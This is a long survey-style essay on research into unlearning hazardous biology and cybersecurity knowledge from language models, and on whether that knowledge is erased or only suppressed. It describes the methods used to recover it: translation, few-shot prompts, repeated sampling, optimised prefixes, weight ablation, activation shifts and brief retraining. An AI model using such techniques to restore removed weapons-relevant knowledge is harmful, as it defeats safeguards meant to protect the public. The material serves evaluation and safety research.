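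The percentage increases are less impressive than they sound. A score of 17.8% is still worse than guessing. In Hindi, the share of questions the model answered rose from roughly 5% to 77%, but its accuracy on those questions fell from 59.4% to 48.6%, so translation mostly got the model to respond. That 48.6% is also not far above the longest-option rule's score in English, and the untreated model scored 71.0%. These results are good evidence that the original 3.0% was meaningless as a measure of knowledge, but weaker evidence about how much knowledge survived.

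Few-shot prompting, which places several answered examples before the question, gave similar results. Five examples from a professional law test raised the RMU-treated Zephyr's biology score from 14.6% to 27.4%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered again fell slightly, to 35.0%. For Llama-3 treated with RMU on WMDP, no rewording or set of examples raised accuracy on answered questions above 35%. Doshi and Stickland regard answers below that level as too close to random to be useful.

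They had more success after a broader attempt to remove all of biology, which used Wikipedia articles as the forget set. Prompting with five examples from a jurisprudence test raised the RMU-treated Llama's overall accuracy from 13.6% to 37.6%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from 34.2% to 42.4%. They reported the most effective of many prompts in each case, which makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is.

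Fan and colleagues compared multiple-choice scores with written answers for twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3 8B. They graded each written answer by whether it implied the original model's answer. Models treated with RMU and with NPO, which trains a model to assign a lower probability to the hazardous text, could get the same multiple-choice score and still write markedly different answers. In one example, models treated with each method picked a wrong letter, which counts as successful unlearning, but produced nonsense when left to write freely.

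Letter scoring can also detect knowledge that a model's written answers hide. Some methods teach a model to reply that it does not know, so it would seem ignorant to a chat user. Fan and colleagues found that these methods look ineffective on letter scores, though the best of them does much better on written answers. Letter scoring compares only the probabilities of the four letters, which gives the model no way to decline, and the correct option often has the highest probability.

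Written answers raise a further problem, which is how many of them to collect. Most evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always prints its most probable next token, so that a question has one fixed answer. Deployed chatbots usually sample, choosing among likely tokens at random. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure what repeated sampling reveals by

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

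where S_j is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the j-th answer reveals and E is the average over random draws. If each answer independently reveals a secret with probability p and otherwise reveals nothing, this equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that leaks only 5% of the time will leak at least once in 64 tries with probability of about 96%.

Leakage rose sharply with k, the number of samples drawn, for almost all the methods they tested on invented authors, news articles and WMDP. They trace part of this rise to the first revealing token. Greedy decoding consistently avoids that token, but once a sample includes it, the model completes the rest with high confidence. But the ranking of methods stayed much the same however many samples they drew, so a single greedy answer may be a fair way to compare two methods even when it gives a badly wrong estimate of how much knowledge either has removed.

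Scoring a model by the most revealing of many answers can count lucky guesses as memory, as one of their own examples shows. A news article reported that bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, would become route 669. Under greedy decoding, an unlearned model replied with a line about the BBC not being responsible for external sites, but one of its 64 samples contained 669. So did one of the 64 samples from a model retrained without the article. Perhaps 669 is an easy guess for the successor to 666. Someone who doesn't know the number would also have to work out which of the 64 answers to believe. The effect of lucky guesses is worst when answers are short. Luck matters far less for a long laboratory protocol, and a single complete leak could be enough.

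### The harmless knowledge next door

A general test like MMLU is a poor check for side effects, because few of its questions are close to the knowledge being removed. This problem was already visible in Li and colleagues' subject-by-subject results. Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell by only one point, but its score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on introductory virology and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security. Its college biology score fell by only about five points.

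A more recent paper, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027, released ahead of its publication year), tests this border region with 100 harmless questions on topics adjacent to WMDP's biology and another 100 for cybersecurity, written with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Zephyr's score on the biology set dropped from 98% to 47% after RMU, while its MMLU score again fell by about a point.

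Their biology questions were checked only by other language models, not by human experts. Strangely, an untreated Llama-3 8B gets 100% on these supposedly expert-level questions but 69% on WMDP's biology questions. Either the new questions are easier than intended or they contain cues of the kind O'Brien and colleagues found. If they contain cues, part of the collapse would again be a loss of test-taking ability.

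Some of the damage is also suppression. ELM, a method that trains a model to answer as a novice would, left Zephyr with 28% on the harmless biology questions. When Diamant and colleagues placed other harmless questions and answers before each one, the score rose to 93%. On the hazardous questions, examples from ordinary school and college biology raised the same model's score from 26.6% to 55.8%, compared with 65.9% before unlearning. The other four methods they tried on Zephyr showed no such recovery and ended between 25% and 29%. Methods with similar starting scores can therefore respond differently to a few added examples.

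Other experiments measure how the damage spreads. *RippleBench* (2025) contains about 353,000 questions arranged by how far their topics are from those in WMDP's biology set. After unlearning with ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the topics became more distant. Two other methods, TAR and GradDiff, caused steep losses at every distance. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports the same proximity effect using the model's own activations to measure distance, and proposes giving nearby harmless examples more weight during unlearning. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes auditing a forget set for likely damage before unlearning begins.

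Vocabulary alone can make an unlearned model fail a question. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced wrong options with terms that are frequent in the unlearning texts. In an abstract algebra question, one wrong answer became "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. The right answer was unchanged and required no virology, but some unlearned models began answering incorrectly or at random. This is expected if unlearning disrupts processing whenever hazardous-looking words appear, and hard to explain if it cleanly removes a body of facts.

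### Which way the errors run

Removal looks better than it is when evaluators count silence or gibberish as ignorance, ask each question only once and in one language, or look for side effects only in distant subjects. Shortcuts that inflate the starting score add to the effect, because the later fall then suggests that the model lost more knowledge than it had. These errors mostly favour methods that disrupt the model on hazardous text, since disruption drives the letter score towards 25% whether or not the model has lost any facts.

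Shortcuts have the opposite effect on a model that lacks the knowledge but otherwise works normally. It can still pick the longest option, so it scores around 40% and seems to have kept much of the knowledge. Repeated sampling can also make it seem to know more than it does, as it did for the retrained model with the bus route. These errors affect data filtering most, because it leaves test-taking ability intact.

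Ranking the two approaches by WMDP score can therefore put them in the wrong order, with a scrambled model at 30% ranked above an ignorant one at 40%. The robust and cloze subsets narrow the gap. By the retraining standard, the fair target is the score of a comparable model that never saw the material, rather than 25%. Obtaining such a model requires a new pretraining run.

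## What returns when an unlearned model is probed or briefly retrained

Researchers have tried to distinguish erased knowledge from suppressed knowledge by reading a model's activations while it processes a question, and by briefly retraining it to see what returns. Retraining has been much more informative.

### Reading the activations

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read some property from a language model's activations, without changing the model. To look for hazardous knowledge, they could record the activations on many questions, train the probe on some of those recordings paired with the right answers, and test how well it predicts the answers for the rest.

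A successful probe can mislead, because it may have learned the task from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, demonstrated this with grammar. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave the same probes a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary had a fixed but random label. ELMo cannot have learned random labels, so a probe can do well on them only by memorising which word has which. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

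selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A larger probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have managed most of the real task by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting models, warns that when selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe used the property of interest or some spurious feature.

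A control with random labels would not catch every problem on a benchmark like WMDP. Memorising the training questions would help a probe little on new ones, since the answer to one virology question rarely gives away another, but the probe might learn that the longest option tends to be right. Running the same probe on a model that never saw the material would be a more useful control.

The logit lens avoids the problem because it involves no training. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A language model's last step converts the activations of its final layer into a probability for every token. The logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

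P_ℓ = softmax(W · h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activations after layer ℓ, W is the model's own table for turning activations into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, the guesses usually become sensible in the middle layers, and the later layers refine them. If the right option scored highest in an unlearned model's middle layers but not in its last layer, the model would have computed the answer and then suppressed it.

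A blank result is much weaker evidence. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeats the word "plasma" from earlier in a passage, but the word ranks low under the lens until the last few layers. The model must have been representing it in some other form. Nostalgebraist also points out that a network could rotate its activations at every layer and still perform the same computation, in which case the lens would show nonsense throughout.

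A more basic problem is that any method of reading activations can miss knowledge that is stored in the weights but never reaches the activations. After RMU, for example, the later layers may still store a fact about influenza that nothing prompts them to produce, so even a perfect probe would find nothing. A well-controlled probe that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, though one that finds the answer is decent evidence that the model has it.

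### What came back in a model treated with RMU

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ran both kinds of test on the same models. They used Li and colleagues' RMU-treated copy of Zephyr-7B and treated another copy with NPO. As a baseline, they trained a third copy to refuse questions on the same subjects, using DPO, a common method that teaches a model to prefer one reply over another. They scored every model by its most probable option letter, so that a refusal would not be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

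The untreated model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The treated ones scored as follows, in per cent:

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempt at recovery | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Brief training on ten harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Cancelling the shift that the treatment caused in the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
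| Switching off a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

The logit lens alone would have suggested that RMU worked, since even the best layer gave only 31.8%. But retraining on ten examples from the retain set, which by definition excludes the hazardous material, brought the score back to 61.6%. That is about 400 more correct answers out of 1,273, far more than the model could have learned from ten harmless texts. Whether training on material closer to the hazardous topics teaches a model the answers again is a separate dispute. A restored ability to take multiple-choice tests can't easily explain the whole rise either, because always picking the longest option gets only 46%.

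Cancelling the shift in the activations is even better evidence that the knowledge remained, because it involves no training. It restored the full original score, and the correction at each layer was the same for every question, so it could not have supplied the answers to hundreds of them. Switching off 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score to 54.0%, and switching off weights is unlikely to add knowledge of virology. RMU left nearly all of the measured knowledge in place, at least in this model.

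NPO is harder to judge. Łucki and colleagues see signs of "deep unlearning" in its lower recovery scores. But the models in O'Brien and colleagues' audit scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions. Every NPO figure in the table is within or below that range, so these tests may have restored little more than the model's use of shortcuts. Training on more harmless data gives a somewhat clearer answer, since 1,000 retain-set examples fully restored the scores of all three models. NPO also did more damage than RMU, lowering the model's general MMLU score by six points rather than one.

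Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning, as practised, does not differ much from refusal training, because the same interventions undo both. Both depend on particular directions in the activations and on a small set of weights, both can be undone by a little unrelated training, and for each, some fixed piece of text restores access across many questions. This is what one would expect if both treatments add a mechanism that reacts to hazardous content and leave the stored knowledge in place.

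The treatments are alike in how easily they can be reversed, but not in everything that happens inside the model. Under the logit lens, the refusal-trained model reached 48.2% accuracy (the paper's text gives 56%), so the right answer often formed inside the model but was withheld from its output. RMU mostly kept the answer from forming, yet it was the easier of the two to reverse. Ranking the models by logit-lens accuracy would therefore have given the wrong order for how easily they could be reversed.

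The comparison is also a little limited by its baseline, which was trained against correct answers on exactly the subjects in the test, unlike an ordinary refusal-trained chatbot. NPO is adapted from DPO, so some resemblance between those two was expected. There was no such reason to expect RMU to resemble DPO, since it works quite differently, yet its unlearning was reversed most completely.

An unlearned model can regain its test accuracy without becoming a usable assistant. Łucki and colleagues found that the added text that restored the most accuracy did not always restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. Other text got the model talking normally again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The scores in the table are therefore good evidence of what is in the weights, but they don't reliably indicate how much help an attacker would get.

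### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested what someone could recover from an unlearned model with public material. For WMDP, they retrained models on general paragraphs about the forgotten subject, based on public articles. They checked that no paragraph directly answered a test question, so that any answers would have to come from the model. GPT-4 then rated the models' written answers to 70 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Zephyr averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1 after NPO and 5.08 after retraining. With gradient ascent, a simpler method that trains a model to predict the forget set badly, the average was 1.67 after unlearning and 5.2 after retraining.

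Those ratings are higher for relevant, well-formed answers, and the unlearned models had been writing near-gibberish. Some of the gain may therefore come from the models writing fluent English again.

The harmless experiments in the same paper are easier to interpret because each has an exact answer. In one, researchers trained a model on information about fictitious authors, applied unlearning, and then retrained it on material about the same authors that never mentioned a particular book by each. The missing titles were invented, so the model could not simply guess them, yet the retrained models produced them more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made the titles harder to recover, but the test does not show whether it erased more of them or left them in the model in a less accessible form.

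A toy experiment suggests why a fact can return even when the retraining data doesn't contain it. Hu and colleagues trained a model on long strings of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, and then applied unlearning until the model stopped producing the pair. When they retrained it on strings that stopped at "Anthony", the model produced "Anthony Mark" again. They argue that unlearning makes each word less likely given the words before it but doesn't remove the association between the words, so "Mark" follows once "Anthony" is likely again.

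The pair returned more often when it had occurred more often in the original strings. After the longest retraining, it came back in 100% of tests if it had occurred seven times, 97% if five times, 23% if three times and 0% if once. The pair that occurred only once may really have been removed, or the retraining text may have been too weakly connected to it to bring it back, so a failure to recover knowledge does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

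With RMU, the result also depended heavily on the question format. After relearning, an RMU-treated model readily answered multiple-choice questions again, but Hu and colleagues could not get it to complete sentences on the same material.

It is less clear which texts best restore forgotten knowledge. Hu, Kale and colleagues had concluded from their benchmark that texts closer to the forgotten topic restore more of it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), because the sets of texts differed in size and some models therefore received more retraining than others. With equal amounts of retraining, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. On Harry Potter material, even "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin used as placeholder text, restored about as much as descriptions of the characters did.

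They argue that when retraining brings back unlearned knowledge, similar sentence structure matters more than similar topic. In a test with fictitious authors, a model that had unlearned some authors' names recovered them after training on questions that asked for other authors' names in the same form. Training on differently worded questions about the forgotten authors was less effective at restoring the names. They suggest paraphrasing the forget set (the data to be unlearned) into many sentence structures before unlearning, and report that this suppresses the recovery.

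Mock Latin placeholder text cannot teach a model anything about Harry Potter, so the recovery after retraining on it suggests that the model still had the knowledge. However, that experiment measured overlap with the original model's wording, and ordinary English will overlap more than gibberish does, so a higher score may not mean that knowledge returned. The results on authors' names are stronger evidence, because only a complete and exact name counted.

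### Unlearning methods built to resist relearning

In response to these results, several recent methods aim to keep the knowledge from returning under retraining, but the earlier ones have not held up well. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retested ten existing defences on Llama-3.1 8B, including several designed specifically to resist retraining. They varied how aggressively they retrained the model, and every defence eventually failed, with scores above 60% on WMDP's biology questions.

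TAR, one of the methods designed to resist retraining, ended at 30.7% after the mildest retraining and above 60% after each of the others. A tester who tried only the mildest version would have judged it a success. But Rosati and colleagues retrained on WMDP's biology questions, so some of the recovery may have been new learning. Even a model whose pretraining had left out the hazardous material eventually passed 60%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these defences would fail against an attacker with suitable training data than that the old knowledge was still there.

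A model may also regain little when retrained because unlearning damaged it generally or barely changed it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, ran the same relearning test on eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1 8B. The RMU version regained about 27 percentage points. Three others regained roughly one point or less, but they had also broken down on ordinary text. Another three regained almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed them. A relearning result means little without the model's score before retraining and some check that the model still works.

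Rosati and colleagues also built their own defence, which is a useful counterexample because it removes no knowledge. A model that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 illustrates how it works. Changing the factors to 2,000 and 0.003 leaves every output the same. But if training then changes the second factor by 0.001, the output for an input of 1 changes by 2 instead of 0.002. The small adjustments made in training therefore overshoot so far that they ruin the model. When applied to an unlearned Llama, the defence left benchmark scores almost unchanged, and the model collapsed at every retraining setting in their main comparison.

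The same paper proves that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it, though the work required grows in proportion to the size of the model. This hardly matters for the question of erasure, because the defence leaves the knowledge in the weights unchanged. A model can therefore resist retraining while keeping everything it knew. The commenters under Roger's essay had raised such a model as a future possibility, and it now exists.

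A model can resist relearning hazardous knowledge and still be trainable on other tasks, though. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a stage after unlearning and reports that the model then recovers less on WMDP but gets better at learning an unrelated task, classifying news articles. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that, after retraining on 60 examples from the forget set, Zephyr answered 63% of WMDP's biology questions correctly with NPO alone and 36% with the paper's addition to NPO. TAR's record is a reason to test the addition against more varied retraining before relying on that gap.

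The most impressive results so far come from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They start from the observation that a model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the rest. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and retraining quickly restores them. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction k that retraining undoes:

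recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, retraining that undoes 99% of the change along the first undoes only about 4.5% along the second. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore concentrates the unlearning on the low-variance directions.

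They tested it with Deeb and Roger's method, retraining the model on 80% of the removed facts and scoring it on the other 20%. MLP Breaking, in the table below, is an existing method that disrupts the parts of each layer thought to store facts. CIR is an earlier technique that filters the shared directions out of each weight update. Scores are percentages on a subset of WMDP's biology questions, on which the original Llama-3.1 8B scored 64.0%.

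| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 |

MCU by itself does little for RMU, and most of the improvement in the last two rows comes from CIR. Still, the full combination is the best evidence against the suspicion that brief retraining always brings unlearned knowledge back. It lost less than one point on MMLU, so a broken model doesn't explain the result. It did nearly as well on cybersecurity, where retraining raised its score from 25.9% to 31.6%.

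The formula describes slow recovery, which does not establish that the knowledge is gone. Xiao and colleagues also argue that retraining on related facts cannot reliably restore the low-variance directions at all, because what those directions encode is specific to each text. But this comes close to the loophole that Deeb and Roger acknowledged in their own test, which a method that hid each fact separately would also pass.

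The final score of 26.4% is also suspiciously low compared with the 39.9% that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model got on the full biology set. Xiao and colleagues used a smaller set of questions that may offer fewer shortcuts, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the gap suggests that hazardous text still disrupts their model. They leave tests of jailbreaks and of rounding the model's weights to shrink it for future work. Those are the most important tests still to run on this method, because Łucki and colleagues restored RMU's full score without any retraining.

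## Whether recovery finds old knowledge or teaches it again

If a model's score rises after retraining, suppressed knowledge may have come back. But the retraining examples may also have contained the answers, or clues from which the model could work them out. Or they may only have taught the model how to take the test, for example to print a single letter or to prefer long options. A recovery test supports the artifact objection only if it rules out these explanations.

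### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to rule out the possibility that retraining teaches the model the answers again. They collected facts for the model to unlearn, chosen so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help in guessing that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, applied unlearning to both, retrained the model on T alone and tested it on V. Since T contains no information about V, any correct answers beyond lucky guesses should come from knowledge that remained in the weights after unlearning. Retraining on T can restore V because unlearning treated both sets the same way, so undoing its effect on one tends to undo it on the other.

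They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four datasets. They split each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, using four parts as T and one as V.

| Dataset | Content | When the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining |
| MMLU | General questions, grouped so that T and V cover different subjects | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, without near-duplicates or skill exercises | Pretraining |
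| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

They tested RMU and two simpler methods. Gradient difference (GD) trains the model to predict the forget set badly and the retain set well. Random incorrect answers (RIA) trains it on false statements built from the wrong options. All three methods worked on plain sentences, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger set the strength of each method so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. They then calculated

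recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

The original model is also retrained on T, so any test-taking skill learned from T raises both models' accuracy. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retained material to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after retraining.

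### What a recovery rate of 88% means

Suppose that, after retraining, the original model scores 60% on V and the unlearned model scores 52.8%. The recovery rate is 52.8/60, or 88%. But a model that had lost every fact would still guess about 25% of the answers correctly, which gives a recovery rate of 42%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores gives a corrected recovery rate of (52.8 − 25)/(60 − 25), or about 79%.

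Chance may also be the wrong thing to subtract, because a model can learn from T how to exploit cues in the questions. A better baseline is the score C that a model which never learned any of these facts would reach after the same retraining. If O is the original model's score and R the unlearned model's, then

recovered share = (R − C) / (O − C)

For the scores of 60% and 52.8%, the result depends heavily on C:

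| Never-taught model's score (C) | Recovered share |
|---|---|
| 25% | 79% |
| 31.2% | 75% |
| 40% | 64% |
| 50% | 28% |

The last row is plausible for WMDP, since some language models scored 50% or more on its biology questions when shown only the answer options. The same two scores could therefore mean either that unlearning hid most of the knowledge or that most of what it hid never came back.

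Deeb and Roger measured C for the invented birthdays. A model that had never trained on them scored at most 31.2% after retraining on T, about ten questions above chance in a set of 157. Picking the best of many attempts adds a few points to that score by luck, so T taught the model very little about V. They ran this control only on the birthdays. Running it on real facts would require a model that knew nothing about the events.

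The date questions are probably reliable without it. Their answer options are four years written in digits, so none is longer than the others, and the date of one event rarely reveals the date of another. WMDP-Deduped is less reliable without it, because removing near-duplicates doesn't remove cues within a question. The samples are also small. Deeb and Roger estimate an uncertainty of up to 5.5 percentage points in each accuracy, so the chance-corrected share in the worked example could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%.

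Xiao and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1 8B, with similar results for RMU. Accuracy on the dates was 68.4% originally, 33.0% after unlearning and 64.3% after retraining. On cybersecurity, the figures were 57.6%, 28.7% and 54.6%. In both cases, the retrained model's score was about 91% of the original, after subtracting chance from both.

Their experiments also provide a rough substitute for the missing control. A model unlearned with the most robust combination of methods they tried reached only 30.9% on the dates after retraining on the same T. If T taught the answers to V, that model should have learned them too. Unlearning might have damaged its ability to learn from T, so the result isn't conclusive, but it makes teaching a poor explanation of the 64.3%.

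### Facts learned late

The results were different for the birthdays. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the two simpler methods, GD and RIA, had rates below 35%. If the original model knew almost all the birthdays, a model that had lost them completely would have a recovery rate of roughly 25% to 31%, depending on whether it performed at chance or like the never-taught model. So the rates for GD and RIA were close to what full erasure would produce.

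That conclusion holds only if the test can detect hidden birthdays. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly had them. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning fell to 35%, even though the layers that stored them had not changed. Retraining on T raised it to 83%. The limited recovery after ordinary GD and RIA is therefore decent evidence of erasure, although those methods might hide facts in a way this check did not cover.

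In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining did recover the information, but some invented names had mistakenly appeared more than once with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger found the error after a peer reviewer asked about duplicates, and fixing it reversed the result. In a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger writes that unlearning seems to have actually removed the information, and warns that tests on facts added by fine-tuning may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. He also notes that this result comes from a single dataset.

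*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a similar failure to recover facts about Salem. An unlearned model answered none of 20 questions on the topic, and retraining it on some of the facts brought back few others. Twenty questions are too few to settle much, but together with the birthday results, this is evidence against the strong form of the artifact objection, which holds that no method has removed any knowledge.

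These results are much less reassuring about weapons knowledge. A model learns hazardous biology in pretraining, from many documents with different wordings, and the same simple methods failed on facts learned that way. It is unclear why fine-tuned facts are easier to remove. Unlike the real facts, the invented birthdays were both random and learned late, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

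### How much information a test can supply

To show that a recovery test can teach a model, Feng and colleagues ran one on Phi-1.5, a small language model with nothing to recover. It was released before the TOFU benchmark existed, so it could not have learned about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors. The researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the 2,000 questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose significantly. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have reported that forgotten knowledge had returned.

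Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations, patterns that connect the training questions to the held-out ones. Some of the gain may also come from authors who appear in both sets. Each author has ten questions, and unless the split kept them together, some could be used for training and others held out. Learning that a writer comes from Kuwait City makes some answers about their books more likely than others. Either way, checking the retraining texts for leaked answers is not enough. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025), by Hu, Kale and colleagues, requires that its retraining texts lack the information needed to answer the test questions, but Phi-1.5 could improve by learning patterns that no one would recognise as an answer.

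Prompts can carry information too. Łucki and colleagues had restored much of an unlearned model's score by placing 100 optimised tokens before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, Feng and colleagues calculate that such a prefix can hold

100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so specifying the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

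1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits

The prefix is therefore long enough to contain the answers the model got right. Specifying only 40% of the answers, which takes 1,040 bits, and guessing the rest also gives a score of 55%.

But the calculation only gives how much information the prefix could hold. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how that could have found the answers to more than a thousand others and encoded them in a form the model could use. The prefix's length doesn't rule out injected answers, but it is weak evidence that any were injected.

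Feng and colleagues support it with an experiment on a small Llama model. They trained one copy on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised the questions, then used that copy and seven of the questions to optimise a prefix. When they put the prefix before the questions, the ordinary copy's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that the prefix had injected knowledge, but the rise amounts to nearly 180 more correct answers, far more than seven questions could supply directly. It seems more likely that the prefix made the model better at taking the test, especially since a score of 53.8% is possible without reading the questions.

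This still weakens the evidence from the original attack. A prefix raised the score by 14 points in a model that had not been through unlearning, so a rise in an unlearned model may have little to do with knowledge that unlearning hid.

### Recovery in one format only

A model that has regained a fact should be able to use it in more than one kind of answer. Feng and colleagues placed an optimised prefix before the biology questions. The unlearned model scored 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, but 26.3% when they checked the text it generated. They conclude that the attack may improve multiple-choice accuracy without showing that the model has the information.

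The second number is hard to interpret because the paper's wording doesn't make clear whether the model chose among four answer texts or wrote its answer without seeing any options. In the first case, 26.3% is barely better than guessing. In the second, guessing would score close to zero, so 26.3% would indicate a fair amount of knowledge. The untreated model's score in the same format is also needed, since even a model that has the knowledge will give fewer correct answers when writing them than when choosing from options.

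A similar gap appeared after retraining. Unlearned models regained their original score when Feng and colleagues compared answer letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The shortfall was largest for NPO. This adds to the doubt about NPO, whose recovered letter scores were already low enough that shortcuts could explain them.

*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) found a related problem with answer letters in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Before unlearning, LLaVA got 99% of the forget-set questions right, but 88% when the options were reordered. A model trained without those questions scored the same either way. LLaVA had therefore partly learned the positions of the right answers, and an unlearning method could remove that without removing any facts.

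The researchers also looked for questions that an unlearned model got wrong in the original order but right in every altered version, which would normally suggest hidden knowledge. In one setting, 13% of the forgotten questions fit this pattern, compared with 26% for the model trained without those questions. In two other settings, the unlearned models had the higher share, by about six points. The study found no sign of hidden knowledge in its main experiments.

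Testers can also miss knowledge that a model still has if their retraining data differs in format from the unlearning data. Feng and colleagues found that retraining tends to need fewer examples when the two formats match. If a developer used research papers for unlearning and a tester retrains the model on multiple-choice questions, the tester may recover little and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

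### Sentences of the same shape

How format affects recovery is clearer from the work of Yoon and colleagues on relearning, which found that retraining on similar sentence structures restores more than retraining on the same topic. Their explanation starts from the kind of answer that TOFU contains, such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti." Most of those words are a template that recurs in many answers, and only the name is specific to this author. They measured the model's average error on each part and calculated

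loss ratio = error on template words / error on the name

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Training the model to suppress many answers with the same sentence structure mostly suppressed that structure, because every example trained against it, while each name was trained against much less. The model stopped giving the name largely because it no longer began the sentence that leads to it.

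To test this, they gave the unlearned model the question and the start of the answer, up to the word "is", and let it continue. It produced the right name about 90% of the time without any retraining, and the added words revealed nothing about the name beyond what was already in the question.

Their retraining on other authors' names had a similar effect. In one set of results, it brought back 20% of the forgotten names after 11 training steps and 80% after 23, while retraining on different questions about the forgotten authors brought back none. The forget set covered only ten authors, but the experiment had the right control, a model trained from the start without those authors, which stayed at 0% through both kinds of retraining.

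Feng and colleagues also used TOFU, and their model that had never been taught the material did improve. The results probably differ because some answers are easier to guess than others. Training on similar material can help a model choose the right one of four options, but it will almost never let the model guess a fictional person's full name. Whether a test using TOFU is sound therefore depends on what kind of answer the model has to give.

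Knowledge from pretraining shows the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. After Llama-2 7B had unlearned Harry Potter trivia, Yoon and colleagues retrained it on questions of the same form about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and other characters. Its answers about Harry Potter improved greatly. Retraining on passages about Harry Potter himself helped little, even though they contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions. In some cases, GPT-4o rated the retrained model's answers higher than those from before unlearning. Retraining on Frodo's birthday cannot have taught the model Harry's, so part of the gain must have come from learning how to answer trivia questions well.

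They also applied unlearning to Zephyr with the WMDP texts and tested it on a passage about two human enzymes. They then retrained it on a copy of that passage in which unrelated words such as "caravans" and "stalactites" replaced the key terms. Afterward, the model answered questions about the enzymes almost as well as it had before unlearning. The altered copy can't have taught it much biochemistry, although it kept some of the original wording, including a hint for one of the questions.

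So retraining can both teach a model something new and recover what it already knew. It taught these models a form of answer, and the content came from what they had learned before. This also weakens the evidence that knowledge was erased when retraining on one kind of text fails to restore it, since text with a more similar structure might have worked.

Yoon and colleagues recommend paraphrasing, which stops unlearning from concentrating on a single template. When they tested this, supplying the start of the answer recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none later on. The model may have lost the names, or it may now suppress them as thoroughly as it had suppressed the template.

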